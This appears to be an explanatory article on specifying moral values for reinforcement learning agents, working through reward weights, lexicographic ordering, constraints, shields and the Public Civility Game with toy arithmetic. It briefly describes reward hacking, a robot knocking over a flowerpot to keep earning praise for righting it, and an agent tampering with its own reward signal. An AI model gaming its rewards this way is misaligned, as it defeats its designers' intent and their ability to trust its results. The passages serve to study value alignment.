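# Building Specified Moral Values into Reinforcement Learning Agents

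## How a moral value enters a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the highest total of numerical rewards. The designer chooses the rewards, and anything left out of them does not affect the agent's behaviour unless something outside the rewards restrains the agent. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) gives the example of an agent that robs a pharmacy to get a drug because the rewards include no penalty for robbery.

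A moral value is a moral aim that the designer wants the agent to respect while it does its job, such as civility, not killing, or helping those worse off. Researchers have tried many methods of building such aims into agents, mostly in small simulated worlds where they can count every breach. The methods differ considerably in their mathematics, but one toy example is enough to show how they work.

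### A robot, a door and a flowerbed

Suppose a robot delivers parcels on a housing estate, represented as a grid of squares. The robot's *state* is its situation at one moment, here the square it occupies. Its *actions* are to move one square in any of four directions or to wait. After each action the robot receives a *reward*: −1 for every move, 0 for waiting, and an extra 20 for the move that brings the parcel to the door. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

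Three routes lead to the door. The garden route takes 6 moves and crosses two squares of flowerbed. The corner route takes 10 moves and crosses one. The paved path takes 12 moves and crosses none. The total rewards for these routes are 14, 10 and 8, respectively. Since the reward does not depend on the flowers, a well-trained robot takes the garden route and drives over them.

The quantity that agents maximise differs from these sums in two ways. First, *discounting* makes later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies the reward at step t by γ (gamma) raised to the power t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and the first step has t = 0. With γ = 0.9, the 20 points for delivery count as about 11.8 by the garden route and about 6.3 by the path, so discounting increases the short cut's advantage. Second, chance can change the sum from one run to the next, so the agent maximises an average.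 If a parked van adds four moves to the path on one day in ten, the path earns 8 points on nine days and 4 on the tenth, an average of 7.6. The *expected return* of a policy is this average of the (usually discounted) sum of rewards. Textbooks often call it the "value", which here has nothing to do with morals. The arithmetic below leaves out both the van and the discount.

At first, the robot does not know what return each action will lead to. Many algorithms keep a score for each action in each state, which estimates the action's expected return, and correct it after every move. SARSA, the algorithm that Wu and Lin used, moves the old score slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted score of the next action. After many deliveries, the 20-point reward at the door has raised the scores of actions in squares progressively further away, and the robot can find its way by picking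 the action with the highest score.

### From "do not trample" to a number

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) splits the work into two steps. *Reward specification* turns the moral value into a reward signal. *Ethical embedding* builds that signal into the environment in which the agent learns, so that the agent's best policies respect the value. This split is useful for other methods too, because either step can fail alone. An agent can perfectly follow a rule that misstates the value, or it can ignore a well-specified rule that carries too little weight.

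Even a rule against driving over flowerbeds is hard to specify. Before learning starts, somebody has to decide whether a robot that crosses two squares of flowerbed commits one violation or two, and whether bare soil in January or a wheel on the edging stones counts, because the agent will receive only the resulting number. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* that moral aims are harder to specify than tasks because people disagree about them, the right answer shifts with context and period, good labelled examples are scarce, and a moral preference should hold in situations quite unlike those of training. They place existing methods on a scale from top-down, where people write explicit rules, to bottom-up, where the agent infers what people prefer from their behaviour or feedback. Written rules are easy to inspect but miss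 cases and may contradict one another. Learned preferences adapt better but come without guarantees. The paper recommends combining explicit moral principles with a learning agent.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a moral value in two parts. The normative part is a set of explicit norms that forbid, permit or oblige certain actions, and the agent receives −1 whenever it does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory. The evaluative part grades actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in its favour). Only positive grades become rewards, so an act that is blameworthy but permitted earns zero. They include both parts because moral philosophy recognises acts that are good without being required, such as charity, and a list of prohibitions cannot express those.

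The robot could lose 1 point for each flowerbed square it drives on and earn 1 point for setting upright a flowerpot that the wind has knocked over. With penalties alone, the best possible score is zero, which the robot can reach by keeping away from flowers or by never leaving the depot. Rewards for praiseworthy acts give it a reason to go out of its way to look for pots. They also allow *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects a high reward in a way the designer never intended. If the robot can knock a pot over and the specification rewards it every time it rights one, it can keep earning points by repeating the two acts.

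The *ethical reward* is the sum of these penalties and bonuses. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if it incurs no penalties and collects as much in bonuses as possible. Their guarantees rest on the assumption that at least one such policy exists. No such policy would exist if flowerbeds surrounded the depot and the norm obliged the robot to deliver.

### Two returns and one choice

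The robot now receives a task reward and an ethical reward after every move. Written as a pair, they form a *vector reward*, and each route has a pair of returns. Leaving flowerpots aside, the garden route has (14, −2), the corner route (10, −1) and the path (8, 0). A route with (7, −1) would be worse than the path on both counts, but the numbers alone don't determine whether (14, −2) is better than (8, 0). Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that vector returns give no complete ordering of policies, so the designer has to supply one. Designers usually do this with a function that turns the vector into one number, which is called *scalarisation*. A designer who cannot fix that function in advance can have the agent learn a set of policies, each best under some trade-off, and leave the choice among them until later.

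The simplest scalarisation is a *weighted sum*. The designer multiplies the ethical reward by a number, the *ethical weight*, and adds the result to the task reward. This gives the agent a single reward, which any standard algorithm can learn from.

| Route | Moves | Flowerbed squares | Task return | Sum at weight 1 | Sum at weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 6 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Corner | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
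| Path | 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At a weight of 1, the robot still tramples the flowers. The path has a higher return than the garden route only when the weight is above 3, so the robot tramples two squares on every trip at 2.9 and none at 3.1. This threshold depends on the map. If roadworks lengthen the path to 18 moves, its return falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 8. A robot with a weight of 4, which kept it on the path before, would then go through the garden again.

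A weighted sum can also make some policies unreachable. No weight makes the corner route the best of the three, because it beats the garden route only at weights above 4 and the path only at weights below 2. A designer who considered one crushed square a fair compromise could not get it by changing the weight. This illustrates the warning by Vamplew and colleagues that linear weights may fail to capture what people intended. Non-linear functions can do better, but they need more complicated algorithms, because the designer has to apply them to the accumulated returns and not to the reward at each step.

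A *lexicographic order* ranks the objectives strictly, with no exchange rate between them, so a lower objective counts only among policies that are equally good on all the higher ones. With flowers first and speed second, the robot rules out every route that tramples the flowers and picks the fastest of the rest. It takes the path whether the path is 12 moves long or 18. Past 20 moves, the delivery loses more reward than it earns, and the best policy that spares the flowers is to leave the parcel in the depot. Reversing the order gives a much weaker commitment, since the flowers would then matter only in choosing between equally fast routes.

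Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues seek policies that maximise the task return among ethical policies only, which makes them lexicographic in effect. Their method finds these policies with a weighted sum, relying on a proof that, under stated conditions, a large enough ethical weight gives the same result as the lexicographic ordering.

### Limits, filters and corrections

A designer can also keep the moral value out of the reward. In *constrained optimisation*, the agent maximises the task return subject to a limit on a separately counted quantity, here the number of violations. People who know nothing about rewards can discuss this limit more easily than an ethical weight of 4. The robot takes the path when the limit is zero, and when the limit is one square per delivery it takes the corner route, the compromise that no weight could produce.

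However, it matters whether the limit applies to each trip or only to the average. If the limit is one square *on average*, the robot can toss a coin before each trip and take the garden route on heads and the path on tails. It then earns an average of 11, compared with 10 for the corner route, and stays within the limit even though it flattens two squares on half its trips. Algorithms of this kind commonly limit the expected count, so they may not suit someone who cares about each individual garden.

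A filter, or *shield*, checks each action before the robot executes it and removes any that would break the rule, so the robot at the edge of the bed cannot choose to move forward. This can stop violations from the first day of training, when the robot still makes many mistakes. The filter must be able to recognise forbidden actions in advance, and it needs a fallback for when every action is forbidden. Tennant and colleagues recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot, pulled between two of its built-in laws, stands still while its human colleagues are in danger.

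Alternatively, designers can correct the choices of an already trained agent, a method called *policy shaping*. The robot keeps its old action scores, and a separate component for moral judgement lowers the score of any action it rates as harmful. This avoids retraining, which helps when training was expensive or someone else did it. But the old scores still lead the robot towards the garden. If the correction applies only at the edge of the flowerbed, the robot may turn back, reach a square where its scores again favour the garden, and go back and forth without delivering the parcel. A filter added after training can cause the same problem, but if the restriction is in place during training, the robot can learn to take the path from the first move.

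In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise both imposing rules as constraints or shields and reducing many moral considerations to one number. They argue for a focus on virtues instead.

### Early work and what followed

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) is an early argument for using reinforcement learning in machine ethics. Earlier systems had mostly reasoned from rules written in formal logic and could not handle situations that no rule covered. The paper proposes treating what is ethical as a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe directly but can gather evidence about, for instance by asking. The agent weighs the burden of asking against the mistakes that an answer would prevent.

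The smaller test, *Cake or Death*, borrowed from Stuart Armstrong, has an agent that gives equal odds to two hypotheses: that baking cakes for people is ethical, and that killing them is. Baking one cake is worth 1 if the first hypothesis is true, killing three people is worth 3 if the second is true, and a wrong guess is worth 0. The expected return is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and 2 for asking first, so the agent asks. If it could not ask, it would kill, because killing has a higher expected return than baking.

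In *Burning Room*, a dilemma devised by Abel and colleagues, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. It can take a short route through the fire, take a long route around it, or ask the owner first, which lowers its reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that in a fire the robot should ask. Their printed figures support this only if the robot puts the chance that the owner prefers the object above about 62%. Before discounting, asking yields 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.0 if the owner prefers the object, while the long route yields 5.7 either way.

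The paper also answers an objection by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a clever enough agent would tamper with its own reward signal. Abel and colleagues reply that the objection applies to an agent that maximises the reward events it observes, but not to one that has the reward function itself and uses it to judge its plans. Both of their experiments were small enough to solve on paper, and neither gave the agent an ordinary task alongside the ethical question.

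Wu and Lin assumed that most human behaviour is ethical whatever people are doing, so records of ordinary behaviour could be used instead of a list of rules. Their method, *ethics shaping*, compares the agent's probability of taking an action with the human probability. If people almost never take the action and the agent takes it more often than they do, the agent receives a penalty. If people nearly always take it and the agent takes it less often, the agent receives a bonus. The size of the penalty or bonus depends on how far the two sets of probabilities diverge. In all other cases the task reward is unchanged, so the agent can still outperform the people in the data at its task.

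Researchers tested ethics shaping in three simulations. In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach milk in the opposite corner. Sixteen babies lie in the room, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by entering its square but hurts a quiet one the same way. The task reward ignores the babies, and there are 48,620 equally short routes, so the robot can treat the babies better with little loss of task reward. With ethics shaping, it hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than it did without shaping, and it comforted more than the simulated humans did. In a driving task, the shaped agent ran over fewer injured cats with no significant loss of reward. In a second driving task, where the agent had to steer towards stranded elderly people to rescue them, shaping led it to rescue many more but slightly lowered its task reward.

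These results show that the shaping mechanism works, but they hardly test the assumption behind it, because the "human" records were synthetic. In the milk task, for example, Wu and Lin generated them from random walks that avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones with a probability of 0.95, so they built the ethical behaviour into the data. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object more broadly that learning from people's behaviour may align an agent with human habits, which are not necessarily ethical.

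The field grew steadily from 2020 to 2023. Much of the work put the ethics into the reward or the objective, as in the robot example, by adding a second reward beside the task reward or by constraining what the agent may do. Another large group of studies used several agents and equated ethical behaviour with the good of the group, often meaning a fair division of resources. Few researchers trained their agents to follow a particular moral theory. Most papers did not state who decided what counted as ethical; in the others, developers, users or human experts decided. Researchers also did not settle on a common way of measuring success.

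### What counts as success

The obvious measure is the number of violations, which are events that the test environment counts as breaches of the specified moral value. An idle agent can score perfectly on this measure, since a robot that never leaves the depot harms no flowers, so the count needs to be read alongside the task return. The *cost of compliance* is the task return that an agent gives up by respecting the value, compared with an agent without that restraint. The delivery robot earns 8 points instead of 14, so its cost of compliance is 6 points. With the roadworks, this doubles to 12, although the robot behaves no better than before. If a method is reported to have few violations but its cost of compliance is left out, a buyer can't tell how much task return it gives up.

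The timing of the count also matters, because an agent that learns from penalties has to incur some first, and in a real garden those early violations would harm real flowers. Wu and Lin counted violations throughout learning, which a final score does not measure, and found that ethics shaping reduced them during that period too.

The hardest requirement is that the value should hold in situations the agent has not met. A robot that has learned scores for one estate may have learned only that certain squares are bad, and nothing about flowers. If someone moves the flowerbed two squares to the left, such a robot will avoid the empty lawn where the flowers used to be and drive through them in their new location.

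## How much weight a moral value needs in the Public Civility Game

The delivery robot spares the flowers at any ethical weight above 3, but that threshold depends on the lengths of the routes, not on the flowers. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues raised this problem with weighted sums in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). The relative scale of the rewards strongly influences what the agent learns to do.

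A small example from *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) illustrates the objection. An agent finds garbage in its path. It earns a task reward of 10 for reaching its destination quickly and 5 for reaching it late. Taking the garbage to a bin makes it late but earns an ethical reward of 1. Throwing the garbage at another agent is quick but earns an ethical reward of −1. If the ethical reward is multiplied by a weight w, using the bin earns more in total when 5 + w > 10 − w, so w must be above 2.5. Doubling the task rewards to 20 and 10 would not change the behavior of an agent with no ethical reward, but it raises the threshold to 5. An agent with a weight of 3 would then throw the garbage at the other agent instead of taking it to the bin.

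A designer who cannot calculate the weight has to find it by trial and error. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of safety tasks for agents that see their surroundings as images, did this for a simple baseline that subtracts a scaled safety cost from the reward. On some tasks, a good scale gave the baseline the highest reward of any method that stayed within the safety limit. But the baseline was highly sensitive to the scale, and tuning was slow and resource-intensive. *HASARD* concludes that the baseline cannot satisfy a safety limit set in advance.

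Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), calculate the weight before the agent starts learning. They prove that a sufficient weight exists whenever ethical behavior is possible, and they give an algorithm that finds it. They test their approach in a small grid world, the Public Civility Game.

### Three ways to deal with garbage

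The moral value in this game is civility. Two agents walk to their destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks the left agent's way. Only the left agent learns, while the right agent follows a fixed routine. The left agent can throw the garbage at the other agent, move it aside without hitting anyone, or push it into a bin.

The task reward is 20 at the destination and −1 at every step before that. The ethical reward has two parts. The norm reward is −10 if the agent throws garbage at the other agent, and the praise reward is 10 if it puts the garbage in the bin. Three policies matter, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call them Unethical, Regimented and Ethical.

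| Policy | What the agent does | Task return | Norm return | Praise return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 |
| Regimented | Moves it aside without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical | Puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 |

These returns fit a discount of 0.7 per step, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give for a training run in their 2022 paper. The agent that throws the garbage takes three steps at −1 and then collects its 20 points, so its task return is −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. Moving the garbage aside takes one more step, and putting it in the bin takes two more. The praise return is only 2.4 because the garbage reaches the bin on the fifth step, so the 10 points are discounted to 10 × 0.7⁴.

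### Why a sufficient weight exists

The theorem depends on two definitions, which use a policy's expected task, norm and praise returns (T, N and E). A policy is *ethical* if no other policy has a higher N or a higher E. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also has the highest T of all ethical policies. The Regimented agent harms nobody, but it is not ethical by this definition because it collects no praise when 2.4 is available.

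According to the theorem, if a finite environment has at least one ethical policy, there is a positive weight w such that every policy that maximises T + w(N + E) is ethical-optimal. The condition that an ethical policy exists is a version of the philosophical principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody can require an agent to behave ethically where doing so is impossible.

The proof eliminates unethical policies by comparing each one with an ethical-optimal policy. The ethical-optimal policy has the highest possible N and the highest possible E. An unethical policy falls short on at least one of them, so its sum N + E is lower by some amount d > 0. The unethical policy's task return may be higher by some amount a. It has the higher total only if a > w × d, so any weight w above a/d rules it out.

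Each unethical policy has its own ratio a/d. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, so one of their ratios is the largest. If the weight is above that ratio, no unethical deterministic policy can be optimal. But at least one deterministic policy is always optimal, so it must be ethical. All ethical policies have the same N and the same E, so the optimal one has the highest task return among them, which makes it ethical-optimal.

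The proof requires a finite number of policies. Suppose an agent can commit a violation of any size x, however small, and gains √x in task return by doing so. The ratio a/d is then √x/x = 1/√x, which grows without limit as x shrinks. Whatever the weight, some violation is small enough to be worth committing, and a higher weight only makes the best violation smaller.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) extends the existence result to an agent with a single ethical signal instead of separate norm and praise rewards. The agent learns one set of action scores for the task and another for compliance, and uses the weight to combine them when it chooses an action.

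### Calculating the weight

A largest ratio exists, but there are too many policies to find it by checking each one. An environment with 100 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 61 digits. The algorithm avoids checking nearly all of them by using the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are best for at least one weight.

The hull can be pictured on a graph where each policy is a point, with its ethical return N + E on the horizontal axis and its task return T on the vertical axis. A weight fixes a direction, and the best policy at that weight is the point furthest in that direction. The hull consists of the outermost points. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that a designer who tries every possible weight will find only policies on the hull. The delivery robot's corner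 route lies inside the hull, so no weight could make it the best.

The algorithm first computes part of the hull, using an adaptation of an existing method called Convex Hull Value Iteration. It needs to consider only combinations of the form T + w(N + E), because the theorem allows norms and praise to share a single weight. Ordinary value iteration finds the best return obtainable from each state by updating its estimates from those of neighbouring states until the estimates stop changing. Instead of one number for each state, the hull version keeps a set of return vectors, each of which is best at some weight. If the hull contains n policies, this takes on the order of n log n times as much computation as ordinary value iteration.

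The next step is to extract the ethical-optimal policies, which are the ones on the hull with the highest N + E. In the Public Civility Game, only the Ethical policy qualifies. Finally, the algorithm looks for a weight at which this policy has a higher total than every other policy on the hull, from every state. Each comparison is an inequality with w as its only unknown. From the starting state they are:

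- Ethical beats Unethical if 0.59 + 2.4w > 4.67 − 10w, so w must be above about 0.33.
- Ethical beats Regimented if 0.59 + 2.4w > 2.27, so w must be above 0.70.

The threshold is therefore 0.70. The harmless agent sets it, since the agent that throws garbage at someone loses so much ethical return that a modest weight is enough to rule out its policy. Unethical and Regimented tie when 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, at a weight of 0.24. The best policy is to throw the garbage below 0.24, move it aside between 0.24 and 0.70, and bin it above 0.70.

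In their 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues shorten the last step by comparing only two policies on the hull, those with the highest and second-highest ethical returns. This is enough because the best policy moves along the hull towards higher ethical returns as the weight rises, so the policy with the second-highest ethical return is always the last to be best before the one with the highest.

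Compliance reduces the task return from 4.67 to 0.59, a loss of 4.08, or 87%. Refraining from throwing garbage accounts for 2.40 of this loss and going to the bin for the other 1.68. The percentage is large because of discounting, as the agent arrives only two steps later. Without discounting, the task returns would be 17 and 15, a loss of 12%.

### Where the 0.7 comes from

The discount also determines the threshold. When the Regimented agent reaches its destination and receives 20 points, the Ethical agent is one step behind, putting the garbage in the bin and earning 10w. The Ethical agent also receives −1 for that step and then 20 points, which count as 14 because they arrive a step later. The delay reduces its return by 20 − (14 − 1) = 7 points, so binning is worthwhile if 10w is more than 7, which means w must be more than 0.7.

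With a discount of 0.9, the agent would lose 3 points from the delay and the threshold would be 0.3. With a discount of 0.6, it would lose 9 points and the threshold would be 0.9. The designer's view of litter is the same in all three cases, and only the agent's discount differs.

The lower switching point follows the same logic. Not throwing the garbage also delays the agent by one step, which loses it 7 points, but this loss comes three steps into the future and counts as only 2.4 at the start. The penalty for throwing counts in full because it comes on the first step, so a weight of 0.24 is enough to outweigh the delay.

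The 2022 paper sets the ethical rewards to −1 and 1 instead of −10 and 10, and its algorithm returns a threshold of 7 instead of 0.7. In both versions, the bonus for binning has to be worth more than 7 points after weighting. The right weight still depends on the reward scales, as Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues object, but a designer who changes the scales can rerun the algorithm to get the same behaviour back.

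A designer who forgets to run it again has no such protection. The 2022 paper seems to contain this kind of mistake. It describes a training run with a weight of 0.71 and a praise return of 2.4, but both numbers belong to the 2021 scale. With ethical rewards of −1 and 1 and a weight of 0.71, throwing the garbage would still be the best policy by a wide margin.

### Optimal policies and learned ones

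Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.71, just above the threshold. They trained an agent at this weight with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of action scores. The agent learned to put the garbage in the bin. In the run described in the 2022 paper, its returns settled at those of the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The theorem, however, covers only policies that maximise the combined return, not those that come close. At a weight of 0.71, the Ethical policy has a total of 2.294 and the Regimented policy has 2.270, a difference of 0.024, or about 1%. Q-learning finds the best policy in a small environment if it tries every action often enough, but a learner whose estimates are off by a few hundredths could easily rank the Regimented policy above the Ethical one. Such an agent might leave the garbage lying about, but it would be very unlikely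 to throw it at anyone, because the Unethical policy has a total of −2.43 at this weight.

A larger weight makes the mistake less likely. At a weight of 1, the lead is 0.72, thirty times as large, and the best policy is the same. The 2022 paper nevertheless looks for the smallest sufficient weight, to keep the environment as similar as possible to the original. This seems the wrong priority for an imperfect learner, at least in a game where the extra weight has no downside.

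Deep reinforcement learning makes large problems manageable by replacing the table of scores with a neural network, but Rodríguez Soto points out that no deep algorithm is proven to reach the best policy. Even with a correct weight, such an agent may not learn to behave ethically.

### Norms and praiseworthy acts

In the 2021 version, the designers chose the rewards of −10 and 10 themselves. The 2022 paper derives the rewards from its definition of a moral value as a pair ⟨N, E⟩, where N is the set of norms and E is the function that grades actions. For civility, N contains one norm, which prohibits hitting the other agent with garbage. E grades binning the garbage as 1 and hitting the other agent with it as −1. The agent may still throw the garbage aside where it hits nobody.

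The two parts must agree, so a prohibited action must have a negative grade and an obligatory action must not. The norms also must not contradict one another, so the definition leaves out genuine moral dilemmas. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend this exclusion with computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if there are good reasons for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

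The designer can turn such a pair into rewards mechanically, weighting penalties and praise equally. They have to grade only the acts they consider praiseworthy.

Binning someone else's garbage is a fair example of an act that is good but not required. The definition of an ethical policy in effect makes it compulsory, because such a policy has to collect as much praise as possible. An agent that breaks no norm but leaves the garbage at the side of the path fails the definition, just as an agent that throws it at somebody does. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) similarly describes the resulting agent as one that acts so that the moral value is maximised.

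Rodríguez Soto considers a version of this objection, asking why a policy that collects 95% of the possible ethical reward should not count as ethical. He replies that if an act really is optional, the designer can leave it out of the specification. That would work, but it would lose the distinction that the grades were supposed to capture, since the agent would then have no reason to do the optional act. He grants that a more relaxed definition would be worth studying. The 2022 paper defends the strict definition as necessary for a proof and compares it to the assumption in game theory that players always maximise their own utility.

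Work on how to represent ethics in objectives and constraints may now be more useful than further work on weights. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, advises researchers to concentrate on this question and to accept as established that multi-objective and constrained methods can produce much ethical behaviour.

### A good deed behind a violation

A moral value can have consistent norms and still fail the theorem's condition because of the map's layout. Suppose the only bin is in a private garden. Entering the garden breaks a norm and brings a penalty of 5, while putting the garbage in the bin brings a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting, the agent's task return is 8 if it moves the garbage aside and 6 if it goes to the bin.

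| Policy | Task return | Norm return | Praise return | Total at weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the garbage aside | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Enter the garden and use the bin | 6 | −5 | 10 | 6 + 5w |

No policy achieves both the highest norm return, 0, and the highest praise return, 10, so there is no ethical policy and the theorem does not apply. A designer who runs the algorithm anyway will get a misleading answer. The algorithm selects the policy with the highest sum of norm and praise returns as its model of good behaviour. That sum is 5 for trespassing and 0 for staying out, so it selects trespassing. At any weight above 0.4, the agent goes into the garden, and raising the weight to make the agent more obedient increases the advantage of trespassing.

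Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate norms from praise to prevent an agent from accumulating good deeds while it ignores its duties. But they give both the same weight, which is safe only if an ethical policy exists. Separate weights would solve the problem in the garden. With a weight of 1 on praise, any weight above 1.6 on norms keeps the agent out of it.

A designer can test for the problem in advance by solving the environment for the norm reward alone, for the praise reward alone, and for their sum. An ethical policy exists only if the highest achievable sum equals the highest norm reward plus the highest praise reward. In the Public Civility Game, the highest sum is 2.4, which equals 0 + 2.4. In the garden, it is 5, which is less than 0 + 10, so no ethical policy exists there.

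### Calculating before learning

All of these calculations require a complete model of the environment. The algorithm computes returns without the agent gathering experience, so it needs the probability of each outcome of each action in every state. It also has to store a set of return vectors for every state. In the Public Civility Game, a state consists of the positions of two agents and one piece of garbage. A map of 20 squares has at most 20³ = 8,000 states, which is easy to handle, but a map of 100 squares can have a million, so larger games require approximations.

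The designer has to work out the ethical policy to find the weight, but Rodríguez Soto argues that training an agent still has a purpose because the designer of an environment may not control the agents in it. Other people may build them with their own learning algorithms, and the designer can only set the rewards so that agents gain most by behaving ethically. He compares this to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. The argument is reasonable, but the designer would still have to know how heavily those agents discount the future. At a weight of 0.71, an agent with a discount of 0.6 would move the garbage aside instead of putting it in the bin.

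Eric Roselló-Marín, Rodríguez Soto and others ran a second test in which the designers lack an exact model. A conversational agent asks survey questions while a simulated user plays the video game Pong, and the moral value is respect. The agent earns a task reward of 1 for each valid answer. It loses 2 points if it interrupts a user who is absorbed in the game, if the answer is slow or invalid, or if it stays silent when the user is free. It gains 1 point for a quick, valid answer from a user it did not interrupt.

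The designers used 500 simulated games to estimate how the user would react, then ran the algorithm on these estimates. It returned a threshold of 0.49237, and they set the weight to 0.5. The threshold is exact to five decimal places only for the estimated user. If the estimates were slightly off, the true threshold could be above 0.5, and the theorem would no longer cover the agent they trained.

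The agent learned to behave much as Rodríguez Soto and his co-authors had hoped. After training, it asked far fewer questions during play than an agent trained on the task reward alone, and it put most of its questions while the user was in the menus. It also took longer to learn. A larger share of its questions received valid answers, which the researchers take as evidence that respectful behavior did not hinder the survey. But the task reward counts valid answers, and an agent can raise its percentage by asking fewer questions. Without the totals, we can't tell how much task reward the agent lost by complying with the moral value.

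The respectful agent also continued to collect penalties, mainly for missing moments when the user was free. It could still count as ethical under the 2021 definition if no policy could have avoided more penalties. The stricter 2022 definition requires a norm return of exactly zero. There may be no policy in this environment that meets this requirement, because the agent loses points whenever a user answers slowly, which it cannot fully control.

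## Several ranked values in a driving task

The agents for civility and respect each had only one moral value. A self-driving car has to spare pedestrians and give its passengers a smooth ride on the same trip, and its designer has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, a 2023 workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extended the calculation of ethical weights from one moral value to a ranking of several. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) published a later version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, in volume 351 of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The new title's "provably incentivising" fits the mathematics better than "guaranteeing", since the proof in the workshop version again covers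 only optimal policies.

### The task as one of the values

In the workshop version, a *value system* is a set of moral values ranked so that, of any two, one comes first. Each value has its own ethical reward.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also treat the agent's own task as a moral value. They call it *achievement*, a name from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, and the task reward becomes the reward for achievement. They hold that the end does not justify the means, so achievement must rank below higher moral standards such as not doing harm. Their formal condition is weaker. It only prevents achievement from ranking first, so it would allow a car that put comfort first, reaching its destination second and the lives of pedestrians last.

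A policy counts as ethical if it is the best in the lexicographic order that the ranking defines. The single-value theorem applies only where an ethical policy exists, but this definition removes that condition because a finite environment always has a best policy in the ranking. When the only bin stood in a private garden, no policy qualified. If respect for property ranks above tidiness, the ethical policy is to stay out of the garden. But this is a weaker standard. If every available policy carried some risk of hitting a pedestrian, the one with the fewest expected collisions would still count as ethical.

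### Why the weights grow

Suppose that safety ranks above comfort and comfort above achievement, and that an agent can choose among three policies with these returns:

| Policy | Safety | Comfort | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 100 |

Policy A is the ethical one. It ties with B on safety and scores one point higher on comfort, while safety alone rules out C.

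To get the same choice from a weighted sum, the designer can leave achievement at a weight of 1, then set the weight for comfort, and then the weight for safety. A's extra point of comfort has to outweigh B's 50 extra points of achievement, so comfort needs a weight above 50, say 51. C has eight more points of comfort than A, worth 408, and 100 more points of achievement, for a total of 508. A's only advantage over C is one point of safety, so safety needs a weight above 508.

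The safety weight has to be this large partly because the comfort weight is already large. The existence proof in the workshop version also works upward from the lowest-ranked value. It finds a weight that puts the second-lowest value above the lowest, merges the two into a single reward, and then treats that reward as the lower of two objectives when it adds the next value.

In the worst case, the weights grow exponentially with the number of values. If every return is a whole number from 0 to 10, an agent might be able to give up one point of a higher value and gain ten points of every value below it. With four values, weights of 1, 11, 121 and 1,331 are enough to keep this trade from raising the total. With seven, the top weight is 1,771,561. Such large weights make learning harder for an agent that has to estimate its returns from experience, because they magnify its errors. At a weight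 of 1,331, an error of 0.01 in the estimated safety return changes the total by about 13 points, more than the 10 points that achievement can contribute at most.

### Finding the weights together

As with a single value, the algorithm first computes part of the convex hull. It then sorts the policies it finds there by the ranking and takes the first as its model of ethical behaviour. The last step, finding the weights, is harder than with a single value because there are several weights and they depend on one another. In the example, the safety weight must exceed 100 plus eight times the comfort weight.

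*Linear programming*, a standard technique for this kind of problem, finds the numbers that minimise a weighted sum while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues fix the weight of achievement at 1 and require all the others to be positive. The ethical policy must also score higher than every other policy on the hull by at least a tiny margin, from every possible starting state. Among the weights that meet these conditions, the programme selects those that give the ethical policy the lowest weighted total, on the assumption that providing rewards uses the designer's resources. For policies A, B and C, it would return a comfort weight just above 50 and a safety weight just above 500.

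This way of choosing weights fails when some violations are unavoidable. The ethical policy's safety return is then negative, so raising the safety weight always lowers the total that the programme minimises and never breaks an inequality. The programme therefore has no minimum. Minimising the sum of the weights instead would avoid the problem.

The inequalities also don't constrain the order of the policies below the best one. With a comfort weight of 51 and a safety weight of 508.5, A correctly comes first, but C comes ahead of B, which the ranking puts second. An agent that narrowly misses the best policy may therefore end up with C instead of B.

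### The car and the pedestrians

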